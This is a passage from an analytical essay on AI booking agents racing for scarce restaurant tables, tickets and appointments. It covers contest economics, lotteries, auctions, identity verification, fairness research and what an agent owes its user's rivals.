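People already spend their own time on the race. If a thousand people each spend 15 minutes at noon trying to book a table, and their time is worth $20 an hour, together they spend $5,000 worth of time. If agents can make the same attempts for $1 each, the total cost falls to $1,000. Everyone still has a 10 per cent chance of getting a table, and each person saves 15 minutes. The $5 in the earlier example would then be worth paying for anyone who values the time saved at more than $5.

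In Tullock's model, however, people don't save money when effort gets cheaper. Ten people competing for a $100 slot still spend $9 each if the price of effort falls by 90%, because they buy ten times as much of it. The settlers in Oklahoma seem to have behaved somewhat like this. Agents save money only if something limits the race, such as a cap on how often they can check, or if extra effort soon stops helping. Agents may also attract new entrants, who lower everyone else's chance of getting the slot.

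A second possible benefit is that agents could win slots back from scalpers. If resellers' bots would otherwise take 40 of 100 tables, and diners' agents got 30 of those first, 30 more parties would eat without paying a reseller. Lower profits might also drive some resellers away. But resellers can buy better software too, and spread its cost over many sales. A $10,000 program would have added only about $1.31 per ticket to the cost of the 7,624 tickets that REPS allegedly bought for one Beyoncé concert. An agent buying one ticket for a fan could be as fast as a reseller's bot, but it would still lack the advantage of having 1,300 accounts.

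The clearest gain comes from filling cancelled tables that would otherwise stay empty. If a party cancels an 8 p.m. dinner at 5 p.m., the first agent watching for openings provides that gain. A hundred more agents checking every second might fill the table five minutes sooner, which hardly matters by then, and they mostly compete with each other for it. Booking platforms could measure the gain by comparing how many late cancellations they refill before and after admitting agents.

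### When better agents cost more

Suppose an agent in the adoption example costs $20 instead of $5. About 375 of the 1,000 people would buy one. An agent then raises its user's chance of getting a table from 2.5 to 22.5 per cent, which is worth about $20, so nobody else has a reason to buy. Everyone, with or without an agent, now expects to gain about $2.50, compared with $10 before agents arrived. The buyers spend $7,500 in total, or $75 for every slot, and more than three-quarters of them still don't get a table. The AI company receives this money, which the restaurant could have collected as a booking fee.

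This calculation assumes that $20 matters equally to everyone. In practice, people with more money would be the most likely to pay, and the others would have a 2.5 per cent chance. A restaurant that charged nothing for reservations so that people on ordinary incomes could come would then give most of its tables to people who could afford a good agent.

Unequal agents can make a race less wasteful. Corchón's survey of contest research, *The theory of contests* (2007), treats unequal contestants separately from equal ones. In a simple example, two equal people competing for a $100 slot each spend $25 and expect a net gain of $25. If one has an agent that gets ten times as much from every dollar, each spends about $8. Total spending falls from $50 to about $17, because the person with the weaker agent has little reason to try. A study that measured only waste would count this as an improvement,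 even though the better agent wins 91 per cent of the time and its rival expects a net gain of less than a dollar.

People may not notice when they have the weaker agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees had AI agents buy and sell their belongings. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or its smallest, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. They sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying; the median price was $12. But people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them.

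Project Deal tested bargaining, in which both people can gain from a trade, and the participants all worked for an AI company. Its results therefore don't directly show who would win a race for tables. A diner would probably find a weak agent even harder to detect than in Project Deal. Someone whose chance of a table falls from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent usually misses out either way, and the booking page shows only that the restaurant is full.

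Better agents also take away an advantage poorer people sometimes had. A student with a free morning could beat a banker to a place in line, because the banker's time was worth more. If agents do the waiting, the student needs one nearly as good as the banker's. A capable free agent would help a lot, but AI companies have good reason to charge for features that win slots, as Meta planned to do with Muse's phone calls.

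## Can a seller allocate slots so that speed does not matter?

A faster agent is worth having only because sellers give slots to whoever asks first. In a *batch lottery*, the restaurant with 100 tables would instead collect requests from noon until 6 p.m. and then draw 100 names at random. A request sent at 5:59 would have the same chance as one sent a millisecond after noon, so there would be no race at noon. But people would have a new reason to cheat, because someone who entered under ten names would have ten chances.

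### A lottery for appointments

The most thorough study of batch lotteries began with visa appointments. In 2014 many Syrian refugees were applying for German visas in Beirut, and the consulate's free interview slots were taken almost as soon as they went online. Yet many of the people who had supposedly booked never turned up. Resellers were taking the slots and charging as much as $500 for one. The German Foreign Office asked economists for advice. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) explained how the resellers made their money and proposed a batch lottery to stop them. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2021.

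Resellers could sell consulate appointments even though visitors have to show identification. A reseller could book a slot under an invented name, find a customer, cancel the booking and immediately rebook it in the customer's name. The cancelled slot went straight back on the website, where the reseller's software detected it first. Consulates tried waiting before relisting cancelled slots, but the delay didn't help people who checked by hand, because software can check a page all day.

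In the proposed lottery, the office accepts one request per identity over a day or a week and then draws the winners. A cancelled slot goes into the next draw, so a reseller who wins under an invented name can't pass the slot to a customer. Resellers therefore benefit only from entering the names of real customers.

Suppose five people want four slots. Two pay a reseller to apply on their behalf, and the other three apply for free. Each of the five has an 80 per cent chance of getting a slot. If the reseller adds five invented names, ten names compete for four slots, and the paying customers' chances fall to 40 per cent. The reseller can't improve on a free application, so the customers have no reason to pay.

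Neither a draw nor fixed names would be enough alone. In a race with fixed names, a reseller could sign up customers in advance and book for them under their real names. In a draw with no identity check at the door, a reseller could enter thousands of invented names and sell whatever they won. A personal agent books under its user's real name, so fixed names would not slow it down, but a draw would remove its speed advantage.

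Hakimov and colleagues tested the idea on 240 people in a Berlin laboratory. In each group, one person could act as a reseller, and three or five others each wanted one of four slots. Each of them valued a slot at 50 to 100 points, and a point was worth two cents. The reseller could pay 150 points to enter the market and then set a price. The groups played 40 rounds, some with first come, first served and some with the lottery.

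In the last rounds with five people competing, 79 per cent of resellers entered the market under first come, first served, compared with 20.5 per cent under the lottery. With three people and four slots, the figures were 47 and 7.5 per cent. When five people competed, resellers made an average of about 23 points a round under first come, first served and lost about 23 under the lottery. The people who wanted slots earned nearly twice as much under the lottery.

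Resellers can leave slots empty even when they lose money. With five people competing, 41 per cent of the resellers who entered the lottery submitted ten or more requests, apparently to block everyone else. This didn't persuade people to pay in later rounds, but some slots went to invented names and stayed empty. When demand was high, about a tenth of slots went unfilled under both rules. Real resellers have more at stake than students playing for a few euros, and they might give up sooner or find tricks that the experiment didn't allow.

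In *Allocation of online appointments*, Hagenbach and Kübler (2021) suggested the same system for foreigners who need residence permits in France, giving them a week to apply. Applicants could rank the times that suit them, and the draw would decide who chooses first. The office would also learn how many people are waiting. Applicants would get proof that they had tried, which they need if they ask a French court to order an appointment. One risk is that officials who can see all the applications might sort them before the draw.

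Even if nobody uses a false name, agents could cause a lottery to leave more people with nothing, because they make it easy to enter many draws. Suppose a restaurant holds ten draws, each for 100 tables on a different night, and 1,000 diners each want one dinner. If each diner enters one draw and they spread out evenly, everyone gets a table. If every diner's agent enters all ten, about 35 per cent of diners win nothing and 26 per cent win two or more tables. The restaurant could prevent this by removing winners from later draws.

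### Auctions

An auction also makes speed unimportant if everyone has time to bid. Ticketmaster began auctioning some of the best concert seats in 2003. Fans bid an amount per ticket, the highest bidders got the seats nearest the stage, and each winner paid their own bid.

Bhave and Budish compared auction prices for 576 concerts in 2007 with eBay resale prices for seats in the same section and row. At the usual fixed price, these tickets would have cost $145 on average, and a reseller could have made $136 on each. In the auction they sold for an average of $274, which left a resale profit of $6. Artists earned roughly twice as much from these seats, and most of the extra money would otherwise have gone to resellers.

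The $6 figure may be too low, because some sellers probably used eBay to get rid of tickets that hadn't sold elsewhere. Tickets resold more than a month before the concert made about $41, while those resold later lost about $24. But even $41 is less than a third of the profit at the fixed price. False identities don't help a reseller much in an auction, since each additional ticket costs about what a fan would pay for it.

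Inexperienced bidders sometimes paid too much. About 14 per cent of winning bids for the best seats were at least 25 per cent higher than necessary. An agent with good data on past auctions could avoid such mistakes, so people with better agents would again have an advantage. Bhave and Budish suggest charging everyone in a row of seats the same price, equal to the highest losing bid. If the 101st-highest bid for 100 similar seats is $60, all the winners pay $60. An agent then needs only the most its user would pay, and a more sophisticated agent would gain little.

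Ticketmaster's auctions had almost disappeared by 2012. Fans find fixed prices simpler, and many dislike seeing seats go to the highest bidder. In the American Economic Association's *Market design and live events* (2023), Budish pointed out that an auction hurts the lucky fan who would otherwise have paid $50 for a ticket worth $200. Artists who want that fan at the show have a good reason to avoid auctions. Ticketmaster may have had a different reason to drop them, because it also runs a resale business that charges fees of 20 to 25 per cent, or $40 to $50 on a $50 ticket resold for $200.

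Some sellers instead set fixed prices using resale data. The Broadway musical *Hamilton* charged $849 for some of its best seats, based on what resellers were getting. It also offered 46 seats a night for $10 through a lottery and banned their resale.

### Waiting rooms, registration and raffles

Most sellers who want to make speed matter less without raising prices use a partial lottery. In a randomised waiting room, everyone who arrives before the sale opens gets a random place in the queue. Someone who came an hour early has no advantage over someone who came a minute early, but anyone who arrives after the opening goes to the back. An agent can help by arriving on time and not missing its turn. It may also have an advantage at the front of the queue, where buyers still compete to choose seats quickly.

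A reseller can enter the waiting room many times from different devices and accounts. If 50,000 visitors are waiting and the first 5,000 can buy, a reseller who holds 1,000 of those places can expect 100 chances to buy. Live Nation says Ticketmaster was blocking 566 million bot attacks a day in late 2025. That figure doesn't show how many got through, and bots that behave like patient customers would be the hardest to spot.

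Fan registration gives the seller more time to look for bots. Fans sign up days before the sale, the seller removes suspicious accounts, and a draw decides who gets a code to buy tickets. The seller can check purchase histories and look for hundreds of accounts that share a payment card. But favouring people with long histories is unfair to someone going to their first concert. Bots can also flood a sign-up page, as RAYE's 1.8 million registrations suggest.

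Sneaker brands run similar raffles in their apps. Customers choose a size and enter payment details before the draw, and the brand charges only the winners. Resellers enter through many accounts with different cards and slightly altered addresses. A brand can count all entries from one address as one, but students in the same hall of residence may then lose their chances.

### From speed to identities

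All these lotteries have the same weakness. Suppose a seller offers 100 prizes and 10,000 people each enter once, so each has a 1 per cent chance. If one more buyer enters under 10,000 false identities, half of the entries are false, and that buyer can expect to win half of the prizes:

| False identities | Prizes the buyer can expect | Each honest entrant's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99% |
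| 1,000 | 9 | 0.91% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 90,000 | 90 | 0.1% |

A lottery therefore protects honest entrants only if false identities are expensive or useless. An entry fee can make them expensive. If a reseller would make $100 on each prize, the first false entry has about a 1 per cent chance of winning and is worth about $1, so a non-refundable $1 fee would remove the profit. But honest entrants would pay the fee too, and together they would pay $10,000, roughly what resellers would have made on all 100 prizes.

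A refundable deposit is easier on honest entrants but deters resellers much less. With a $50 deposit, a reseller has to put up $500,000 for 10,000 entries. Borrowing that for a week at 12 per cent a year costs about $1,150, and 50 prizes bring in $5,000. The deposit would still exclude fans who can't spare $50 for a week.

Deposits on bookings themselves have a similar problem. A reseller who sells four out of five tables for $125 each and forfeits a $25 deposit on the fifth loses only $6.25 per sale. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that deposits and cancellation fees make first come, first served less attractive to resellers but don't stop resale when demand is high. Deposits work better against a diner whose agent books three evenings and cancels two, because holding the extra tables now costs the diner money.

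### Names on tickets

Sellers can also make false identities useless by putting a name on each slot and checking it at the door. Tickets to Miley Cyrus's Hannah Montana tour cost no more than $64, but resellers asked more than $2,000 for some of them. She then tied the tickets for her 2009 tour to buyers' credit cards, which fans had to bring to the concert. Bhave and Budish list Bruce Springsteen, Metallica and U2 among the other performers who have tried non-transferable tickets.

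Organisers often say they will check names and then don't, because checks are expensive and they want a full venue. Russia's 2018 football World Cup allocated tickets by lottery, but resellers still sold them. Hakimov and colleagues suggest checking a few people at random and turning away anyone whose ticket has the wrong name.

The checks would have to be fairly frequent. Suppose a ticket costs $100 and a fan would pay a reseller $200 if entry were certain. With a 5 per cent chance of being turned away, the ticket is still worth $190 to the fan. The organiser would have to check half the crowd to bring that down to $100 and remove the reseller's profit. Fewer checks are enough if fans travel. A fan who also spends $300 on a train and a hotel values the whole trip at $500, and would pay a reseller only $100 for the ticket if the organiser checked one person in five.

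Non-transferable tickets can also leave seats empty. At the 2012 Olympics in London, large blocks of seats were empty because corporate sponsors held many tickets that their guests didn't use. A better system would refund returned tickets and draw new winners for those seats. This would help a fan who falls ill without letting resellers choose the replacement.

### Checking that each entrant is a person

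Identities tied to a passport or identity card are probably the hardest to invent, especially if someone checks the document at the door. But few private sellers can check a document number against government records, and a photograph of a document is easier to fake than the document itself. A seller that stores thousands of passport numbers also becomes a target for thieves. Requiring these documents excludes people without valid papers, who may include foreigners waiting to renew a residence permit.

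Payment cards are more convenient because a bank has already checked the customer. But they are a poor way to count people, since one person can have several. New York's investigators found two ticket brokers with nearly 250 cards between them, and REPS's staff allegedly used virtual cards. Requiring a card also shuts out many teenagers and people without bank accounts.

*Proof of personhood* is an attempt to show that an account belongs to a unique human being without necessarily revealing who that person is. The best-known version is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A device called an orb scans a person's eyes and issues a digital credential. The scan lets the company refuse to give the same person a second credential.

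Musicians have begun reserving tickets for people with a World ID. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand* reports that the singer Ricardo Arjona did this with some tickets for his November 2025 shows in Guatemala. Thirty Seconds to Mars plan to do the same in five German and British cities in 2027, according to Gadget Review's *30 Seconds to Mars Is Making Fans Scan Their Eyes*. Fans who accept the eye scan also get a free second ticket and a merchandise voucher. Those who refuse can buy only in the ordinary sale.

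World ID had about 17.9 million users in April 2026, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). That is too few for most sellers to require it of everyone. Fans who live far from an orb can't easily join, and some people have eye conditions that make scanning difficult. The privacy risk is also unusually lasting, because people can't replace their eyes the way they can replace a stolen card number. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the company to stop collecting scans there.

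A unique person may also be working for a reseller. In the lottery with 20,000 entries and 100 prizes worth $100 each, a borrowed identity is worth only 50 cents. But a reseller who can use it in 100 similar draws could pay its owner up to $50, which would tempt some people. The seller still has to check names at the door to stop this.

### Recognising an honest agent

A seller may accept entries from agents if it can tell which software is making a request and for which person. Websites have traditionally recognised software by its internet address or the name it sends, but several companies can share an address, and anyone can copy a name.

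*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes digital signatures instead. The company behind an agent keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key at a web address. Its agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, which only someone with the secret key could have produced. The website can then limit or block that company's agents without affecting others. In September 2026, the proposal was still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

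A valid signature shows only that someone with the secret key signed the request, not that the agent behaves well or that a person authorised its actions. A company whose agents have a bad reputation can also start again at a new address. For scarce slots, the main weakness is that one company may sign for millions of users. If 5,000 signed requests arrive for 100 tables, they could come from 5,000 diners or from a reseller with 5,000 accounts.

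Payment companies are trying to connect agents to customers. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets an agent before giving it a signing key under its Trusted Agent Protocol. The agent then tells the shop whether it intends to browse or buy, and whether the shop already knows the customer. It can also send payment details.

Visa (2026) announced on July 2 that agents were making real purchases from European sellers, including the travel company lastminute.com. More than 30 card issuers were taking part. Customers authorised the payments with passkeys, which usually work by unlocking a phone with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

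Mastercard has its own system, Agent Pay, and in March 2026 it introduced Verifiable Intent, developed with Google. Verifiable Intent creates cryptographic proof that the customer authorised the purchase, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys* (2026). *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) presents it as a way to know that an agent did exactly what its user asked.

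These systems should help settle disputes about whether a customer approved a payment. They don't stop a reseller from approving 1,000 purchases on different cards, or show that the buyer will use the tickets or that the agent waited its turn. They are also little use for free clinic appointments or restaurant bookings without a deposit, because there is no payment to authorise.

Proof of personhood could fill part of this gap. Axios reports that World is working with two software companies, Okta and Vercel, on ways to confirm that a real person approved an agent's action. A lottery could then accept one entry per verified person, whether that person or an agent sent it.

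### Choosing a rule for each kind of slot

**Public appointments** suit a batch lottery best. The office checks identities anyway, and charging the market price would defeat the purpose of a public service. Urgent cases should have their own slots, because a random draw doesn't account for need. Hakimov and colleagues also suggest extra lottery tickets for people who have waited a long time. If someone cancels the day before, too late for a weekly draw, the office could draw from a list of people willing to come at short notice.

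Most **restaurants** have tables to spare, so first come, first served works well enough. The few that fill up every night could hold a draw, allow one open request per diner, and take a deposit towards the meal. They could offer late cancellations to a randomly chosen person on a standby list, with 15 minutes to accept, so nobody on the list would gain from checking the booking page every second. But the restaurant would need to ask for the winner's name or card at the door, or resellers would enter the draw.

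**Concerts** are harder because thousands of people arrive within an hour or two, which makes it difficult to check identities. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) notes that batch lotteries are unlikely to work where these checks are too burdensome. An artist who mainly wants revenue can charge market prices, by auction or otherwise. One who wants cheap seats for fans needs a registration period, a draw, named tickets and enough checks at the door to make resale risky. *Hamilton* combined the two approaches by selling some seats for $849 and others by lottery for $10, although checking 46 lottery winners is much easier than checking 15,000 concertgoers.

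Requiring sneaker raffle winners to collect their shoes in person with identification would stop most entries under invented names. But a real winner can resell the pair immediately, since no one checks the wearer's name later, as a venue can check a ticket holder's at the door. As long as a brand sells shoes for $150 that collectors will buy for $400, people who don't want to wear them will enter the raffle. To change that, the brand would have to raise the price or make more shoes.

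## What do people regard as fair when there is not enough for everyone?

The dislike of auctions that helped to end Ticketmaster's was already common in the 1980s. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, reported a telephone survey of 191 adults in the Vancouver area. The interviewers described a football team with too few tickets for its next game. It could auction them, draw names, or sell them first come, first served. People said which method they thought most fair and which least fair:

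| Method | Most fair | Least fair |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 68% | 7% |
| Lottery | 28% | 18% |
| Auction | 4% | 75% |

The researchers pointed out that this is the reverse of the ranking by economic efficiency, which puts the auction first and the queue last because waiting is wasteful. Respondents in the 1980s probably imagined a line of fans outside a stadium. An online sale that ends within a minute is also first come, first served, but the survey doesn't show that people would think it equally fair.

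The dislike of auctions seems to depend largely on who gets the money. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) reports a question from surveys in Toronto and Vancouver about Cabbage Patch dolls, then a toy craze. A shop that has been sold out for a month finds one doll in its storeroom a week before Christmas and auctions it to its customers. Of 101 people, 74 per cent called this unfair. When the interviewers added that the proceeds would go to UNICEF, only 21 per cent called it unfair. The doll still went to the highest bidder, so most of the objection must have been to the shop profiting from the shortage.

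The same surveys help explain why restaurants don't raise their prices on busy nights. Most people thought it unfair for a popular restaurant to charge $5 extra for a Saturday-night reservation. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that customers feel entitled to the usual price. They accept an increase when the seller's costs rise, but not just because more people want the product. Many said they would take their business elsewhere, with 68 per cent willing to switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was closed.

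These questions were about sellers, so they show little about how people would judge a buyer who sends an agent. The researchers also stated a broader rule, that a person should not gain "by simply imposing an equivalent loss on another." They measured losses against what people already felt entitled to, so the rule does not forbid winning a scarce slot, with or without an agent, just because someone else misses out. Nobody is entitled to a particular table before noon, but someone who has waited in line for an hour probably feels entitled to their place.

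### Rules made by the people waiting

The psychologist Leon Mann studied how people defend their places in a queue. In August 1967, about 10,000 people lined up at the Melbourne Cricket Ground for their last chance to buy football tickets, and Mann's team interviewed 216 of them between 6 and 8 in the morning. According to the summary of his results in *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014), many fans organised shifts in which one person could hold up to four places while the others were away. About 30 per cent of those interviewed belonged to a shift system, compared with 39 per cent of those near the front.

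Fewer people approved of keeping places for others in general. Near the front, only 25 per cent considered it permissible, less than the share who were taking shifts themselves. They may have distinguished friends who took turns through the night from a friend who arrived at dawn to claim a place. If so, they would probably have objected to a personal agent, because its user does none of the waiting.

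The psychologist Stanley Milgram had his students push into at least 120 lines in New York, at railway stations, betting shops and elsewhere. *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* describes how the student stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here," and faced forward. The student left after a minute, or sooner if someone objected.

In most of the lines, nobody objected physically or aloud. Someone physically removed the intruder or tapped them on the shoulder in 10 per cent of the lines, and someone objected aloud in 21 per cent. In another 15 per cent, people only stared or gestured. The person directly behind a single intruder objected 36 per cent of the time, and the next person 14 per cent. When two students pushed in together, these figures rose to 87 and 43 per cent.

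Everyone behind the intruder loses the same amount of time, so delay alone can't explain why the nearest person objected so much more often. That person seems to have had a special responsibility to defend the line. In some trials, the person directly behind the intruder was a student who said nothing, and the first real customer behind the student objected no more than 20 per cent of the time.

Bernd Schmitt, Laurette Dubé and France Leclerc (1992) later ran 120 trials at Grand Central Station to test whether the reason for cutting in line mattered. When an intruder just stepped into the line, the person behind reacted 37 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent when two more people were waiting behind that person. When the intruder pretended to be joining a friend, the figures were 10 and 13 per cent, even though the delay was the same. Leclerc told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that people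 also didn't mind much when a bank teller closed for a break, and concluded that "social justice is important, too."

People may object to queue-jumping even when they lose nothing by it. *Cutting in Line* (Allon and Hanany, 2012) describes a 2008 study of an overnight queue for concert tickets, in which breaches of the queue's rules upset fans even when the breaches made no difference to the outcome. So a diner who would have missed a table anyway might still resent losing it to an agent.

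But people can enforce these norms only against someone they can see. In an online queue, nobody stands directly behind the agent. Only the seller can tell an agent to go to the back, and the seller may have no reason to.

People in some queues let those with a good reason go first. Passengers about to miss a flight often ask to go ahead at airport security, and a paediatrician in Haifa put up a sign asking patients to let urgent cases through. Allon and Hanany used game theory to work out when such customs can last. If people meet only once, the only stable outcome is that nobody lets anyone go ahead. People who meet repeatedly may let urgent or quick cases go first, since each may need the same favour later. This works only if others can sometimes discover a false excuse, for example by seeing the supposedly desperate traveller sitting in a restaurant, and then stop granting the favour.

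A concert sale is much closer to the first case, because thousands of strangers compete once and never meet. A neighbourhood restaurant may be closer to the second, since its owner can remember which regulars have told the truth. AI-written pleas like the ones Ashwin Deshmukh receives at his Manhattan bistro make it harder to tell who is being truthful. If every agent can write a moving excuse, owners may stop making exceptions, which would hurt people with real emergencies most.

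### Why each rule can seem fair

One reason to use a queue is that it rewards effort. Someone who comes at dawn gives up sleep for a ticket, and a rival who wants it as much can do the same. A queue also serves people in order of arrival, which leaves the seller less room for favouritism. A study described in UCLA Anderson Review found that people are more likely to accept a rule when it uses a resource that everyone naturally has in equal amounts. Waiting often meets this test because everyone has the same number of hours in a day, whereas some people have more money than others.

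People see queues as less fair when they are reminded that some people have less free time than others. The study asked about food assistance that people could get only by visiting a government office. Participants rated this as less fair when they learned that some applicants worked during the office's opening hours. This suggests that people approve of queues partly because they assume waiting is about equally hard for everyone.

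A **lottery** is fair for a different reason. In *Selecting People Randomly* (1984), the philosopher John Broome connected the fairness of a draw with the claims people have on a good. If ten people have equal claims to one hospital bed, giving it to the tallest would be unfair to the other nine. A draw can't satisfy all ten claims, but it gives each an equal chance. A draw also ignores how much people want something, which may be why only 28 per cent of the Vancouver respondents ranked it as the fairest way to sell football tickets. A fan who has followed the team for 30 years may not think a casual visitor has an equal claim.

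A **price** shows what people are willing to give up, though paying $200 for a ticket is a bigger sacrifice for some people than for others. Kahneman and colleagues also asked why people accept a market price for a house or a painting but not for a dinner reservation or a football ticket. They answered that someone who buys a house can usually sell it again, so a high price doesn't feel like a loss. If they were right, easy online resale may have made high ticket prices more acceptable since the 1980s.

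**Need** matters most for medical and public appointments, where people's claims are often unequal. A patient with chest pain has a stronger claim to the next appointment than one who wants a routine check, whoever called first. A random draw between them would be unfair on Broome's account, because it would give unequal claims equal chances. But someone has to judge need, and patients have a reason to exaggerate it. Hardly anyone would want sellers of restaurant tables or concert tickets to investigate which customers need them most.

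Sellers often combine these rules. Figures quoted some years ago in Outside the Beltway's *Wimbledon's Lines* show that the tennis tournament sold 55 per cent of its tickets to the public, mostly through a ballot. On most days, it kept 500 tickets for each of the three main courts for people who queued in person. Another 30 per cent went to members, sponsors and other insiders. The last 15 per cent went to holders of debentures, which guarantee a seat for five years, and one had recently sold for about $122,000.

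### Paying someone else to wait

People paid others to wait in line long before they could send an AI agent. In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel described companies in Washington that hired people, some of them homeless, to queue for seats at congressional hearings. Lobbyists took over the places shortly before the doors opened. In New York, people paid line-standers as much as $125 to get them free tickets to Shakespeare plays in Central Park.

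Sandel made two objections to paid line-standing. The first is that it is unfair, because people who can't afford a line-stander have less chance of getting in. The second is that payment corrupts the thing being given out. The free plays are meant as a gift to the whole city, and a hearing is part of democratic government, so he thinks selling access to them treats them as merchandise and ignores their purpose. This second objection would apply even if everyone had the same income.

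Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply in *Markets Without Limits* (2016) that you may do for money anything you may do for free. If a friend may hold your place as a favour, a stranger may do it for $50. They also argue that convention mostly determines what a payment expresses, and that people can have good reason to change a convention that prevents useful trades. Paid line-standing benefits both sides, because the lobbyist saves a morning and the line-stander earns a day's pay.

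Ordinary people don't seem to follow this principle consistently. Oberholzer-Gee (2006), in *A Market for Time Fairness and Efficiency in Waiting Lines*, offered randomly chosen people in queues up to $10 to let a stranger cut in. Most agreed, and higher offers made agreement more likely, but only a small minority took the money. They may have seen a high offer as a sign that the stranger was in a real hurry. Oberholzer-Gee attributes their refusal of the money partly to a feeling that people shouldn't exploit a shortage. The experiment shows that many people who will do this favour for nothing are uncomfortable selling it. This doesn't refute Brennan and Jaworski, whose principle is about what is permissible.

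Suppose an agent waits in an online queue for free Shakespeare tickets, and its user pays nothing for it. Sandel's fairness objection becomes much weaker, because a student can send an agent as easily as a lobbyist can. Whether his corruption objection still applies depends on why paying a line-stander was wrong. If it was wrong because it turned a gift into merchandise, the free agent avoids the objection, since nobody has sold anything. If it was wrong because it let people skip the sacrifice of waiting, using the free agent is worse than paying a line-stander, since someone who spends $125 on a place has at least shown that they want to see the play.

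Brennan and Jaworski's principle implies that if sending a free agent is acceptable, charging for the agent is acceptable too, but it doesn't show that sending a free agent is acceptable. Many of the football fans Mann studied rejected even unpaid place-keeping. A friend who holds your place gives up a morning to do it, so few people can ask for this favour often. It does little harm when it is rare, but it could have a very different effect if a million people can ask an agent to do it every day.

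The number of people in line matters because a line-stander can hold a place for someone who would otherwise have stayed at home. If a lobbyist would have queued in person, hiring a line-stander leaves the people behind no worse off, but if the lobbyist would not have queued, everyone behind loses a place. The second case is likely to be common with AI agents.

### When waiting costs nothing

Suppose a theatre gives away 100 seats and 1,500 people would like one. Of these, 150 care enough to wait overnight, and the rest would give up after a few minutes. In an ordinary queue, only the 150 stay, and two-thirds of them get in. Now suppose the theatre moves the queue online and all 1,500 people send agents that can wait indefinitely. If the agents are equally quick to join, each person has a 1 in 15 chance, and the 150 keen people can expect only 10 seats between them. The theatre still serves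 people in the order they arrived, but the effect is the same as drawing names at random.

If only some people have agents, the result can be less fair than a draw. Suppose 300 of the 1,500 have agents that always join the queue before anyone can do so by hand, and keen people are no more likely than others to have one. The people with agents get every seat, and the 120 keen people without agents get none, even though they were willing to wait all night.

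A queue measures commitment only while waiting takes time or effort. Agents can therefore keep a queue's numbered places and strict order while removing much of the reason people thought it fair. Earlier technology had already started to do this. *Re-thinking queue culture*, a later critique of Mann's account, argues that communication technology has made waiting a thinner experience and that waiting time has increasingly become something people pay for.

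A queue that demands people's time isn't always worth preserving. The food assistance study suggests that people think a queue is less fair when some applicants can't spare the time to wait. An agent could hold a place for someone in that position, such as a nurse working a night shift. A theatre that wants to reward devotion can still ask people to come in person, as Wimbledon does. Some fans have camped there overnight because they enjoyed it, even before the semi-finals and finals, for which the queue offered no tickets.

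Order also matters for reasons unrelated to effort. Someone who has spent six months on a waiting list for surgery has lived with the illness all that time, even if an agent filled in the form and kept their place. Treating equally urgent patients in order of arrival therefore still makes sense, provided agents can't get their users onto the list earlier than people who apply by hand.

People's views of agents may also change as they become familiar. Kahneman and colleagues observed that terms people first see as unfair can become the standard for judging later ones because they are normal, not because they are just. Diners may eventually stop complaining when agents take the tables, just as many have got used to online sales that end in a minute. The lack of complaints would be poor evidence that the agents had become fair, especially if the people who kept losing had stopped trying.

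## What does an agent owe its user, and what does it owe the user's rivals?

A user asks her AI agent to book a table at a popular restaurant one evening next week. The agent finds tables free on Thursday, Friday and Saturday. It could ask which evening she prefers and risk losing all three while she thinks. Or it could book all three in her name and cancel two later. The restaurant's software would accept the bookings, and few laws would forbid them. She would be better off, but until the agent cancelled the extra bookings, two other parties might find the restaurant full.

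How an agent should act depends on what it owes its user and the user's rivals. A *partisan* agent does everything lawful and honest for its user, as a lawyer does for a client. A *fair competitor* also respects the purpose of the seller's rules. A *policy agent* does only what it could accept every agent doing. An *impartial* agent weighs a rival's needs against its user's. Knowing why it is permissible for people to harm their competitors helps in choosing among these.

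### Why may competitors harm each other?

Everyday morality often asks people to hold back because everyone gains if everyone does, as when passengers take their newspapers with them and all get a cleaner train. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, the philosopher Joseph Heath (2007) points out that competition instead pushes people to match each other's efforts. When one runner trains harder, the others have to train harder too, and the most talented runner still wins. The runners have given up their free time for nothing, but the spectators get a better race. Heath considers a competition healthy when outsiders gain more than the competitors lose. Steroid use also forces other athletes to keep up, but it damages their health, so he considers that kind of competition unhealthy.

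The same reasoning justifies ordinary business. A petrol station that cuts its prices takes customers from the one across the street, and drivers pay less. Heath notes that buyers also compete when a price is so low that not everyone can get what they want. Some offer more, and the higher price signals to the rest of the economy that the product is scarce.

A race between agents at noon has few of these benefits, because it changes neither the price nor the number of dinners. Heath's argument therefore supports racing for tables much less than it supports price-cutting by petrol stations.

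A diner may still take a scarce table because the restaurant owed nobody a table, and a winner who followed its rule for allocating tables has taken nothing that belonged to the others. Since this reason depends on following the rule, it allows an agent to compete on the restaurant's terms but doesn't justify everything that might improve the user's chances.

Heath's own limits support the same conclusion. A good competitor obeys the rules even when nobody is checking, and doesn't exploit unintended loopholes. A business also shouldn't profit by pushing its costs onto others, as an agent does to the booking platform when it loads a restaurant's page every second.

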